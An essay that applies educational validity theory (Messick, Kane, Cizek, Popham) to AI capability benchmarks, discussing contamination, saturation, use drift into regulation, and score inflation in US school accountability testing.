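# AI capability benchmarks used for purposes they were never validated for

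## What it means for a test to be valid for a use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be science questions, mathematics problems or programming work, and the scoring rule turns a model's answers into a number, usually the percentage it gets right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model. Investors, customers and legislators then use them for their own purposes, some of which have little to do with comparing models. Psychologists and educators, who have been testing people for more than a century, have long asked whether a score meant for one purpose can be used for another. The theory that addresses this question is called validity theory.

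### How a benchmark score arises

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had heard years of grand promises about machine translation and vision, and wanted to check whether the research it funded was making progress. The agency set concrete problems, gave everyone the same public data, and measured the resulting programs on data it had held back. A classic benchmark still consists of a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for instance, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and the metric is the share of evaluation images that a program labels correctly. Most benchmarks for today's language models have no training portion. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*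 (2026) describes one simply as a curated set of questions with answers.

The arithmetic is usually trivial. If $x_i$ is 1 when the model solves problem $i$ and 0 when it fails, the score on $n$ problems is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

so a model that solves 400 problems out of 500 scores 80%. That number is a record of what happened on those 500 problems. Every further statement about the model is an inference from it.

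### Validity belongs to the use

Most specialists use the definition of validity in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook published jointly by three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. The *Standards* define validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". Shepard (2016), an education researcher at the University of Colorado, stresses that this wording treats interpretation and use as a single idea rather than as two steps, finding out what a score means and then deciding what to do with it. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is free to read among AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announces a committee to revise it.

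Read strictly, the definition rules out the phrase "a valid test", and the associations call the phrase incorrect when it is used without qualification. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who had made the point in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test shows why validity has to be judged separately for each use. The test gives consistent results, and high readings are associated with prostate cancer. But Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, point out that doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men. Readings are often high when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it does find often doesn't help. The test remains useful for monitoring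 patients already diagnosed and treated. The test is the same in both cases, so a general verdict on it would be wrong about one of them.

The associations also require a test's developer to state which interpretations and uses the test is for, support each with evidence, and warn against likely uses that nobody has checked. Anyone who uses the scores for another purpose must justify that use with a rationale and, where the existing evidence does not cover it, with new evidence. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an examination shown to identify medical students fit to pass a course in paediatrics. That evidence does not justify using the examination to license paediatricians.

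The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the instrument, not of its use. On their account, an instrument is valid if the thing measured causes the readings. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to establish it, and that seems right. But Borsboom's account is little help when a test is put to a new use. By its standard, a thermometer is valid whether or not a temperature of 38 degrees is a good reason to close a school.

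What counts as evidence depends on the claim. Often the claim concerns a construct, meaning an ability or property, such as reasoning or programming skill, that nobody can observe directly. Four kinds of evidence come up constantly:

- Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the domain they stand for.
- Criterion evidence concerns whether scores go with a criterion, the real-world outcome that they should predict or stand for.
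- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence is the lack of such agreement with measures of something else, so that a test of reasoning does not turn out to rank people by vocabulary.

*BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching the items of more than 20 AI benchmarks, shows how the first and third can fail. The items available for the use "writing programming functions" are heavily skewed towards Python, and the ranking of models changes from one subset of items to another.

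### Kane's chain of inferences

A list of kinds of evidence doesn't show which kind to collect first. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes writing down every claim that lies between the observed performance and the decision, then testing those claims. This chain of inferences, with evidence for each, is a validity argument, though Kane uses that term only for the second stage and calls the first the interpretation/use argument. Cook and Hatala explain the chain's four inferences for teachers of medicine, so the example here is a trainee doctor carrying out a procedure on a simulator while an examiner fills in a checklist.

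The scoring inference runs from what the trainee did to the marks on the checklist. It assumes that the marks capture what mattered in the performance, and the evidence for it lies in how people wrote the checklist and trained the examiners. Next comes generalization, from these marks to how the trainee would do across all the tasks that the test might have contained. That depends on how many tasks there were, how somebody chose them, and whether a second examiner would have given the same marks. Extrapolation leads out of the simulator to real patients. Here the natural evidence is a comparison between simulator scores and the trainee's later work on the ward. The decision inference, finally, takes that real-life performance as a good reason to do something, such as letting the trainee work unsupervised. It needs evidence about what follows from passing and failing people at the chosen mark.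 (Whether such consequences are part of validity has been in dispute since the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that they are.)

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. For example, perfect agreement between raters on a thousand checklists does not show that the simulator resembles a patient. A claim also needs stronger evidence the more ambitious it is and, as Cook and Hatala add, the more harm a wrong decision would do.

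Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a warning that matters particularly for AI, where different people tend to produce different parts of the chain. Two inferences may each have good support and still fail to join up. Writing $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ for "inference $C$ has enough support for its declared use", Reynolds puts it as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

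where $C_2 \circ C_1$ means drawing the first inference and then the second from its result. One study may test a bare model on legal questions, and another may test memos that lawyers have checked. Both are about "legal work", but the second does not start from what the first established. Reynolds cites the vendors of legal research tools who advertised their products as free of invented content because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

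### Two threats, and two ailments of benchmarks

Validity theorists group most validity problems into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. An anxiety test has this problem if it includes questions about a racing heart but none about worry. Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite problem, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct. For example, scores on a mathematics test written in difficult English depend partly on how well test-takers read English.

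The second heading includes contamination, the most common complaint about AI benchmarks. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it is meant to work out, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that many high scores therefore mix these two different abilities. The size of the effect is hard to estimate for a given model because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

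A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, which leaves some thirteen errors in 10,000 images, too few to rank the methods by. Such a score can be accurate and uncontaminated, but there is very little left to learn from it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this matters for regulators because a score on a contaminated or saturated benchmark carries less information about the model than it used to, which weakens any rule that relies on it.

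### One score, three readings

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 coding problems. To solve each one, a model must fix a bug in an existing program so that the program passes a set of automated tests. A new model scores 80%, up from its predecessor's 74%.

A researcher who reads the result as "better than the last model" needs only the first two inferences. Scoring is sound if the automatic tests accept good repairs and reject bad ones, which experienced programmers can check by reviewing a sample of passes and failures. People skip this check too often. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used set-ups for testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) and found none for which anyone had assessed the judging step in a form that the paper's own model of error could use. Automatic tests can be wrong even though they give the same verdict every time.

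For generalization, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three sufficient conditions: the problems are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the first. The third is a matter of calculation. With 500 problems, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a naive comparison of the two models has a margin of about 5.2 points around the difference of 6. But both models attempted the same problems, and one can do better by counting only those on which they disagree. Say the new model solved 60 that the old one failed, and failed 30 that the old one solved. The margin then shrinks to

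$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{90 - 30^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points, and the lead is fairly secure.

Rankings are also less sensitive to a benchmark's flaws than scores are. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the evaluation set of ImageNet, a famous benchmark for classifying images, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. A flaw can distort a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. Contamination can do this. If the new model's training data run up to last month and its predecessor's stop a year earlier, the new model has had more chances to see the answers. So this first reading still needs a check for contamination, say by writing fifty fresh problems and running both models on them.

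An employer reads the same 80% as "can do an engineer's job". This claim is an extrapolation beyond the test setting, and it depends on the absolute score, which did not hold up in the ImageNet case. Freiesleben and Zezulka would split the extrapolation into two steps, first from this benchmark to others of the same kind and then to the task itself. The second step suffers from construct underrepresentation, because engineers also decide what to build, review other people's code and talk to customers. Suppose that repairs like those in the benchmark fill 30% of an engineer's hours. A model that can do 80% of them covers 24% of the hours, on the generous assumption that the repairs it can do take as long as the ones it cannot. The benchmark provides no evidence about the other 70% of the job's hours.

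The employer's reading could still be true. To support it, someone would have to study what engineers spend their time on, give the model a fair sample of that work inside real companies, and record how much of it colleagues accept without fixes. Repeating this with many models would show whether the benchmark score predicts how much work is accepted. Even a high correlation would not be enough, because models with higher scores might do better work while none of them does it well enough. The employer would also need to know how good the work is when a model scores 80%.

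Lastly, a legislator reads it as "the state must regulate this model" and proposes a threshold of 80%, at or above which a model needs a licence. This adds the decision inference. Reynolds's warning applies here, because evidence for the employer's reading is not half the evidence for the legislator's. The legislator presumably cares about harm, for instance from models that help criminals break into computers. That requires a separate extrapolation, from repairing faults to exploiting them, and a study of the model in ordinary companies has little bearing on it. The legislator also needs evidence that licensing reduces the harm at an acceptable cost, and that 80% is a sensible threshold compared with 70% or 90%. Salaudeen and colleagues remark that even a perfectly measured property can support an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the real consequences of misclassification.

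Chance also matters more when a law sets a threshold. If the 500 problems are a random draw, a model that would solve 82% of all such problems has about an 11% chance of scoring below 80% and falling outside the law, and one that would solve 78% has about a 15% chance of being covered by it. A researcher can treat these errors as ordinary noise that the next benchmark will correct, but for a developer they can determine whether a product needs a licence. The developer may also have an incentive to release a model that scores just below the threshold, at 79%.

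### The framework of "Measurement to Meaning"

*Measurement to Meaning* is the closest thing to a manual for applying these ideas to AI. Salaudeen and colleagues ask the reader to settle, in order, whether the claim concerns a construct or something directly measurable, what exactly the claim is, and whether the evidence supports it. They call anything directly measurable a criterion, which is a wider use of the word than the one above. They then describe five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results hold in other settings) and consequential (the effects of using the test).

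*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the version for policymakers, uses GPQA as its main case. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The paper reports that the set has 448 questions and that experts with doctorates answer 65% of them correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because the set excludes medicine, engineering and open-answer questions. It gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability. Supporting that claim would require, among other things, results on reasoning outside science and a comparison with real examinations from graduate programmes.

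The *Standards* treats validity as one thing supported by several kinds of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework keeps the forms of validity separate, so a user can sometimes do without a theory of the construct. If scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, they may be used for that prediction even though nobody can say what "mathematical reasoning" in a machine is. This approach is practical, and sound for narrow claims. Its weakness is that a correlation alone is established only for the models studied. Developers change how they train models every few months, and users then have grounds to expect the correlation to persist only if they have some understanding of why the two scores went together.

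### Use drift

The legislator in the example may never have decided to do without a validity argument. Someone reports a score for researchers, a newspaper repeats it, and a committee that needs a number eventually puts it in a bill. We can call it use drift when scores come to serve a purpose for which nobody has made a validity argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe something similar across the whole field, where benchmarks went from a tool for funding decisions to a means of justifying claims that their designers never had in mind.

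Use drift is a different fault from a flaw in the benchmark itself. If the automatic tests in the coding example reject a fifth of all correct repairs, and do so more often for some models than for others, the researcher's comparison already fails and the tests need fixing. Even if the tests are perfect, a legislator who adopts the score still needs evidence about harm and about the threshold, and the rule in the *Standards* makes the legislator responsible for supplying it. A benchmark can have both faults, and critics often use evidence of one to argue for the other.

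Not every change of use is drift. Someone who takes an existing test, identifies the assumptions behind the new use and checks the doubtful ones has done what the associations ask, and may save a good deal of money by not building a new test. Drift leaves the new use unsupported but not necessarily wrong, since evidence collected later may favour it. A use can also lose its support without changing. A benchmark that separated models well in its first year may be contaminated and saturated by its third, and a researcher who still ranks models by it is relying on an argument that is no longer sound.

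## Whether the consequences of using a test count toward its validity

Suppose a state gives its high school pupils an end-of-course biology exam that measures their knowledge of biology well. The state then requires pupils to pass it to get a diploma, and more of them drop out. Validity theorists disagree about whether the dropouts count against the exam's validity or only against the state's policy. The question comes up whenever people put scores to a new use, because a new use can do harm without making the scores less accurate.

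### Messick's table

The best-known case for counting consequences is Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which restates ideas from his 1989 handbook chapter. Messick was a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker. He combines two distinctions: whether someone interprets the scores or uses them, and whether the justification rests on evidence or on consequences.

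| | Interpreting the scores | Using the scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness for the purpose |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus the values that the interpretation implies | All of these, plus social consequences |

For the top left cell, the state has to show that scores on the exam reflect knowledge of biology. For the top right cell, it also has to show that this knowledge is relevant to deserving a diploma and that the exam is worth its cost. The bottom left cell concerns the values that come with a label. If the state renames the exam a test of "college readiness", it implies something about the pupils who fail, and it needs to check that the scores support that implication. The bottom right cell adds the effects on pupils, including those who drop out.

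In *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*, Orton first describes the two rows of Messick's four-cell table as facts and values. But Messick concedes that the rows overlap, since consequences are themselves a form of evidence. He also rejects "consequential validity" as the name of a separate type of validity. He takes the presence of construct validity in all four cells to show that validity is a single thing.

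Messick counts a test's bad effects against its validity only when they result from a flaw in the test. His condition is that "adverse social consequences should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity", by which he means construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose pupils fail a biology exam and drop out. If they knew the biology but couldn't follow the difficult English in the questions, the dropouts are evidence of a flaw in the exam. If they never learned the biology, their scores are accurate, and Messick treats the harm as a problem of social policy. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A contaminated AI benchmark has the same fault, so if a customer buys a poor model because memorised answers raised its score, the harm could be traced to the benchmark.

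The table and the tracing condition fit together awkwardly. Under the tracing condition, dropouts who really know no biology are not a sign of invalidity. Yet they belong in the bottom right cell, and Messick defines validity as a summary of both the evidence for a use and its actual and potential consequences. The most consistent reading is that tracing determines when a consequence is evidence about what the scores mean, while the cell also covers whether the use is worthwhile. Messick's critics can accept the tracing condition but object to calling the rest of the cell validity.

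Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), objected instead that the table lets people settle the top left cell and put off the others indefinitely. She preferred to begin with what a testing practice claims to achieve. In one of her cases, a school that uses a test to place a child in special education is claiming that the child will do better there. If the special classes don't help, an accurate test doesn't make the placement right. In a 1997 journal debate, she defended including consequences in validity on the same grounds. She argued that validity had been about the uses of tests for decades and that nobody can evaluate a use without looking at its effects, so Messick had not added anything foreign to the concept. Cook and Lineberry make a similar argument about medical education in *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2016). They treat an assessment as an intervention, like a mammogram,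 whose benefits have to outweigh its costs and adverse effects.

### The case for separating meaning from use

James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, took the other side in the 1997 debate, in an article subtitled "Right Concern, Wrong Concept". He agreed that test makers and test users should investigate consequences. But he held that validity is the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores, and that a foolish decision made afterwards cannot make those inferences less accurate. Teachers and officials already struggle with the idea of validity, and the extra meaning would confuse them further. Keeping consequences separate from validity also protects unwelcome results. If bad effects could make a test invalid, a school district could dismiss its low scores because they were embarrassing.

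Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, go further and remove evidence and interpretation from the definition as well. They consider a test valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the world, whether or not researchers have discovered it, and validation is the work of finding out. Consequences don't count toward validity, because what happens after a test cannot change what caused the scores on it. A test of "general reasoning" also cannot be valid if there is no such attribute, however well its scores correlate with those of other tests. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

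The biology exam example comes from Gregory Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015). Cizek, who teaches educational measurement at the University of North Carolina, distinguishes two questions: what the scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Even if the exam closely matches the biology curriculum, the state needs a separate reason to withhold diplomas, and a fall in the dropout rate would not show that the exam covers the curriculum. But the second question depends on the first, because nobody can defend using scores whose meaning is unclear.

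Cizek proposes separate evidence for the second question: the consequences of testing, its costs, the alternatives to it, and its fairness (for instance, whether pupils had a chance to learn the material and fair notice of the requirement). He would borrow the methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes are worth having. Messick called validity an "integrated evaluative judgment" of inferences and actions, but Cizek objects that nobody has produced such a judgment in the decades since.

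### Two versions of the biology exam

The camps' verdicts depend on why the pupils failed.

| | Pupils fail because they have not learned biology | Pupils fail because the English is too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Messick | No flaw in the scores, but the dropouts weigh in the judgment of the use | Invalid: the harm traces to construct-irrelevant variance |
| Shepard | Use not valid unless the requirement achieves what the state claims for it | Use not valid |
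| Popham | Accurate inference; the dropouts are a separate question | Inaccurate inference about these pupils |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Valid if knowledge of biology causes the differences in scores | Knowledge causes some of the differences and reading ability causes others |
| Cizek | Meaning supported, use still to be justified | Meaning unsupported for these pupils, so the use fails too |

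Everyone finds a fault in the right-hand case. In the left-hand case they disagree about the word "valid", but none of them would say that the exam's accuracy is enough to justify the diploma requirement. So much of the dispute is about wording. They still disagree about whether the people who run a test can call their work finished once they know what its scores mean.

The record gives some support to Cizek here, since treating consequences as part of validity has evidently not been enough to get them studied. The 2014 *Standards* lists consequences among the sources of validity evidence, but Cizek observes that the methods for justifying a use are far less developed than those for establishing what scores mean. Too often the loudest or best-funded parties decide which uses are legitimate.

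A better objection to the separation is that a use can change what the scores mean. Once a diploma depends on an exam, pupils have a reason to prepare for the exam instead of learning the subject. Cizek accepts that evidence gathered after a test is in use can sometimes expose a badly specified construct, but he considers such cases rare. He takes an example from the psychologist Robert Guion, in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to them that the men, who had longer arms, were too cramped to work quickly. The men's higher failure rate showed that the test of packing speed partly measured arm length.

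In machine learning, the evidence on this point is mixed. After researchers had tuned their methods to ImageNet for years, models scored lower on a rebuilt version of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which is hard to explain if tuning had caused it. The researchers who rebuilt the test attributed the gap to small differences in how they had collected the images. Heavy use therefore does not always spoil a benchmark, but ImageNet is a poor guide to language models, whose training data may include the test questions.

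### Who answers for a new use

In the biology example, the state both runs the exam and makes the diploma depend on it. With AI benchmarks, one party usually runs the test and another decides what depends on the result. All the camps could accept the rule in the *Standards* that whoever adopts a test for a new use must justify that use. Messick would ask more of developers than Popham would, because he wants them to anticipate likely effects as part of validation, though he admits to "some trepidation" about anyone's ability to forecast them.

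The adopter often cannot make the necessary checks. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that most people who draw conclusions from a benchmark did not build it, and have no control over how its builders sampled the problems or kept them separate from training data. They ask benchmark curators to stay in close contact with users and to publish their design choices. If the problems are secret, a legislator who wants to write the benchmark into a law cannot inspect them.

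Developers can reasonably be held responsible for what only they can know, such as who has had access to the problems, and for warning against misuses they can foresee. Whoever adopts the benchmark for a new purpose is responsible for the new claim and the consequences of acting on it. A developer who learns of the new use and starts to advertise it becomes an adopter too, and can no longer avoid that responsibility by saying someone else changed the purpose.

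### Inductive risk

Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Cizek that an interpretation of a test score can be sound even when a use of the score is unjustified, but they still include consequences in the validity analysis. They adopt three conditions from Kane for decisions based on benchmark scores: the decision rule must reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it, it must be fair across subgroups, and it must not affect the wider system worse than other rules would.

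They also consider consequences when no decision is planned, through inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Their example is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers entered 160 models to predict six outcomes for American teenagers, such as school grades and whether the household suffered material hardship, from a survey that had followed some 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a layoff. If people wrongly conclude from such scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, governments may give up on predictions that would have made their policies more effective. Governments may also misallocate resources by relying on algorithms that don't work, if people wrongly conclude that outcomes are predictable.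 The scores alone don't establish which mistake to guard against more carefully. Freiesleben and Zezulka make only the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor.

A little decision theory shows how the costs enter. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true given the evidence, $A$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

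$$(1-p)\,A < p\,R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

Suppose a benchmark result makes it 90% likely that a model cannot help anyone break into computers. A researcher choosing which model to study next, who considers a false reassurance about as bad as a false alarm, needs only 50% and can accept the claim. A regulator who considers a false reassurance 99 times as bad needs 99%, so 90% is not enough. The score means the same thing to both, so Popham could accept all of this. But neither can judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing what decision it will be used for.

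The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to this kind of argument in 1956. He held that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Benchmark publishers can partly do this by reporting scores with margins of error, but they still have to choose a metric, and every metric weights some errors more than others. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. A model that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the sick, so choosing accuracy as the metric means deciding that missing them matters little.

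### Power over the choice of benchmark

Branford and Kraft consider wider consequences, for the people who build, use and study AI. They find in benchmarking four of the five "faces" of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished. The first is exploitation, because researchers everywhere work to raise scores that mainly large companies can turn into profit. The second is marginalisation, which affects those who lack the computing power to compete or whose work no leading benchmark covers. The third is powerlessness, because others take part but have no say in what counts as success. The fourth is cultural imperialism, because the outlook of a few Western institutions passes for a neutral standard.

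Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. They also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which over-represented men and Western places. They explain that such bias spreads because training data costs money and data about other regions does not improve a model's score on a benchmark about the West, so developers have little reason to collect it.

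Messick's tracing condition is useful for sorting these complaints. If a benchmark is presented as a test of world knowledge but most of its questions are about the West, it underrepresents its construct, and the harm to users elsewhere is a validity problem even by Popham's standards. The complaint that poorly funded laboratories cannot compete is different, because a flawless benchmark would exclude them just as much, and perhaps more if it were more respected. Cizek would treat that complaint as a matter of fairness and costs. Branford and Kraft would object to separating the two complaints, because they think the same concentration of power produces both the flawed measurements and the exclusion.

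Their argument is stronger on how benchmarks cause harm than on how much harm they cause. They don't estimate how much research benchmarks have diverted, or what researchers would otherwise have done. They also go too far in claiming that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and shut outsiders out. ImageNet was among the most visible benchmarks, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a comparison of 16 models whose ranking on it carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks.

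The rule in the *Standards* about who is answerable depends on there being an identifiable adopter, but a benchmark can become the standard for a whole field through thousands of reasonable choices that nobody would call misuse. Branford and Kraft, following the political theorist Maeve McKeown, call the result an "avoidable" structural injustice, meaning that nobody designed it but some participants have the power to change it. They assign those participants, mainly the large AI companies, the greater share of responsibility, and ask regulators to provide for local, recurring evaluations that the people affected can contest.

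### What the dispute changes when a test should go

In the ordinary case, the camps would stop the same uses of a test. If the scores no longer mean what people take them to mean, every use that relies on that meaning has to stop until someone repairs the test. If the scores are sound but one use is harmful, only that use has to stop, and teachers can keep using the biology exam to see what their pupils have learned.

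Shepard and Popham differ over who has to prove what. For Shepard, a state that cannot show any benefit from its diploma requirement has an incomplete validity argument, and the exam's technical staff should report that. On Popham's view, the same staff can truthfully report that the exam is valid, and anyone who objects to the requirement has to take the matter to the legislature, probably with evidence of harm. In a dispute between officials and critics with few resources, this difference may well decide the outcome, because the side without the burden of proof can wait.

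Institutions also strongly favour keeping the tests they have. According to the Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice*, people who evaluate testing programmes already in operation cannot simply advise users to abandon a programme and have to look quickly for ways to improve it. The evidence is rarely so bad that starting over is the only option.

It is therefore important to find the source of a harm before trying to fix it. Plainer English would help the pupils who failed because of the wording, but not those who never learned biology. Similarly, adding questions about Africa and Asia to a benchmark can correct a Western bias but would not change the cost of competing. When a harm does not come from a flaw in the test, the user can either stop using the test for that purpose or accept the harm. Messick and Cizek would both have the user compare the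 alternatives first, including ways of reaching the goal without a test. A state that drops its exam, for example, may end up awarding diplomas based on teachers' impressions, which nobody has validated either.

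## School achievement tests used to judge teachers and schools

Diploma exams judge the pupils who take them, but American officials have also used pupils' test scores to judge teachers and schools. Achievement tests are usually used to estimate how much reading or mathematics a child knows, often by comparison with a national sample in the same grade. Judging the child's teacher is a separate task, and for a long time few people tried to use test scores for it.

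In the 1980s many states and districts went from using tests only to follow pupils' progress to holding schools and teachers accountable for the results. In the 1990s Kentucky promised teachers money if their schools' scores improved. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to test reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their targets faced sanctions, from letting pupils transfer elsewhere to replacing the staff. From 2009 the Obama administration offered grants, and later exemptions from parts of the Act, to states that agreed to use test results in judging individual teachers. Many states wrote such a requirement into law between 2010 and 2015 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*).

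### Campbell's law

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had done their job, because the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but would stop being so once the scores became the aim.

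He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The law is also hard to test with scores alone, because a score that rises through good teaching looks the same as one that rises through drilling. One way to tell them apart is to give pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. Another district pulled out weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. Daniel Koretz worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Lorrie Shepard was a co-author.

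The district tested its third-graders every spring with a commercial multiple-choice test and published each school's median score. Until 1986 it used one product, which the researchers call Test C, and from 1987 it used a competing product, Test B. The scores are grade equivalents. A typical American pupil seven months into third grade scores 3.7, so a difference of 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

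In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The score fell to 3.7 when Test B was introduced, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. Part of the fall occurred because Test B compared pupils with a more recent, higher-scoring national sample. But anyone following the published scores would have concluded that the schools had got worse and then recovered. AI models' scores later showed a similar drop when a new benchmark replaced SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

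In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83 after an adjustment for the sample, about four months below the district's result on the same test in 1986. Measured against a national sample of about the same age as Test B's, the median was 3.7, six months below the same schools' result on Test B. Five of the 36 schools did at least a year worse on Test C than on Test B, and one did more than three years worse.

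Pupils had not necessarily become worse at mathematics, because the 1986 score was probably somewhat inflated too. Teachers knew Test C well by then. The median school scored 3.7 both times pupils took a test that nobody had prepared them for, in 1987 and in 1990. The scales of the two tests differ too much to rely on this match, but it suggests that pupils may have learned little extra mathematics during the recovery to 4.3.

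Koretz and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations. To see whether pupils had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, they gave some pupils a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one, and the median scores differed by no more than a month. A change in the school population was not the cause either, since the average share of minority pupils had hardly changed. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions, and used pupils in two other districts to put it on the same scale. The pupils being studied scored seven months lower on that test in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

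The other reading results were less clear. The schools' median score fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and had risen by only one month by 1990. By then, the median scores on Tests B and C were about equal, but the Test C median was still four months lower than in 1986.

In Kane's chain of inferences, generalization held in mathematics because the results carried over to another version of Test B. Extrapolation from Test B to third-grade mathematics, which is what parents care about, failed because the results did not carry over to other tests of the subject. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study does not identify the district or the tests. The objection is fair, since the evidence comes from one grade in one district, and it makes the later comparisons of whole states more important.

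### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Score inflation is Koretz's term for the part of a gain in test scores that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject. Researchers look for it across a whole state by comparing results on the state's test with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils. NAEP produces no results for individual teachers, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

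In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the two should have moved more or less together and that the state gains were "bogus". In Texas in the 1990s, minority pupils made large gains on the state test but much smaller ones on NAEP. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* explains that RAND researchers had become suspicious of the Texas scores after they gave their own tests in a few schools and found an odd relationship between the two sets of results.

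Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that scores can rise misleadingly even if every question is a good one, provided that teachers can predict roughly what will come up and neglect other material that matters. This can happen even with a test like Kentucky's, which was designed around the state's own teaching standards. Suppose fourth-grade mathematics consists of 100 skills, and the test draws on the same 40 every year. At first pupils master 24 of these 40 and 36 of the other 60. Teachers then move some lessons to the tested skills, and pupils master 30 of the 40 but only 30 of the 60. The score rises from 60% to 75%, while the total number of skills mastered stays at 60. The test underrepresented its construct from the start by omitting 60 of the skills, but this did little harm until teachers had a reason to favor the tested ones.

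Teachers in Kentucky gave a similar account. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Officials could dismiss such reports as complaints from people who dislike being accountable, so *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends independent confirmation from a second test instead of relying on them.

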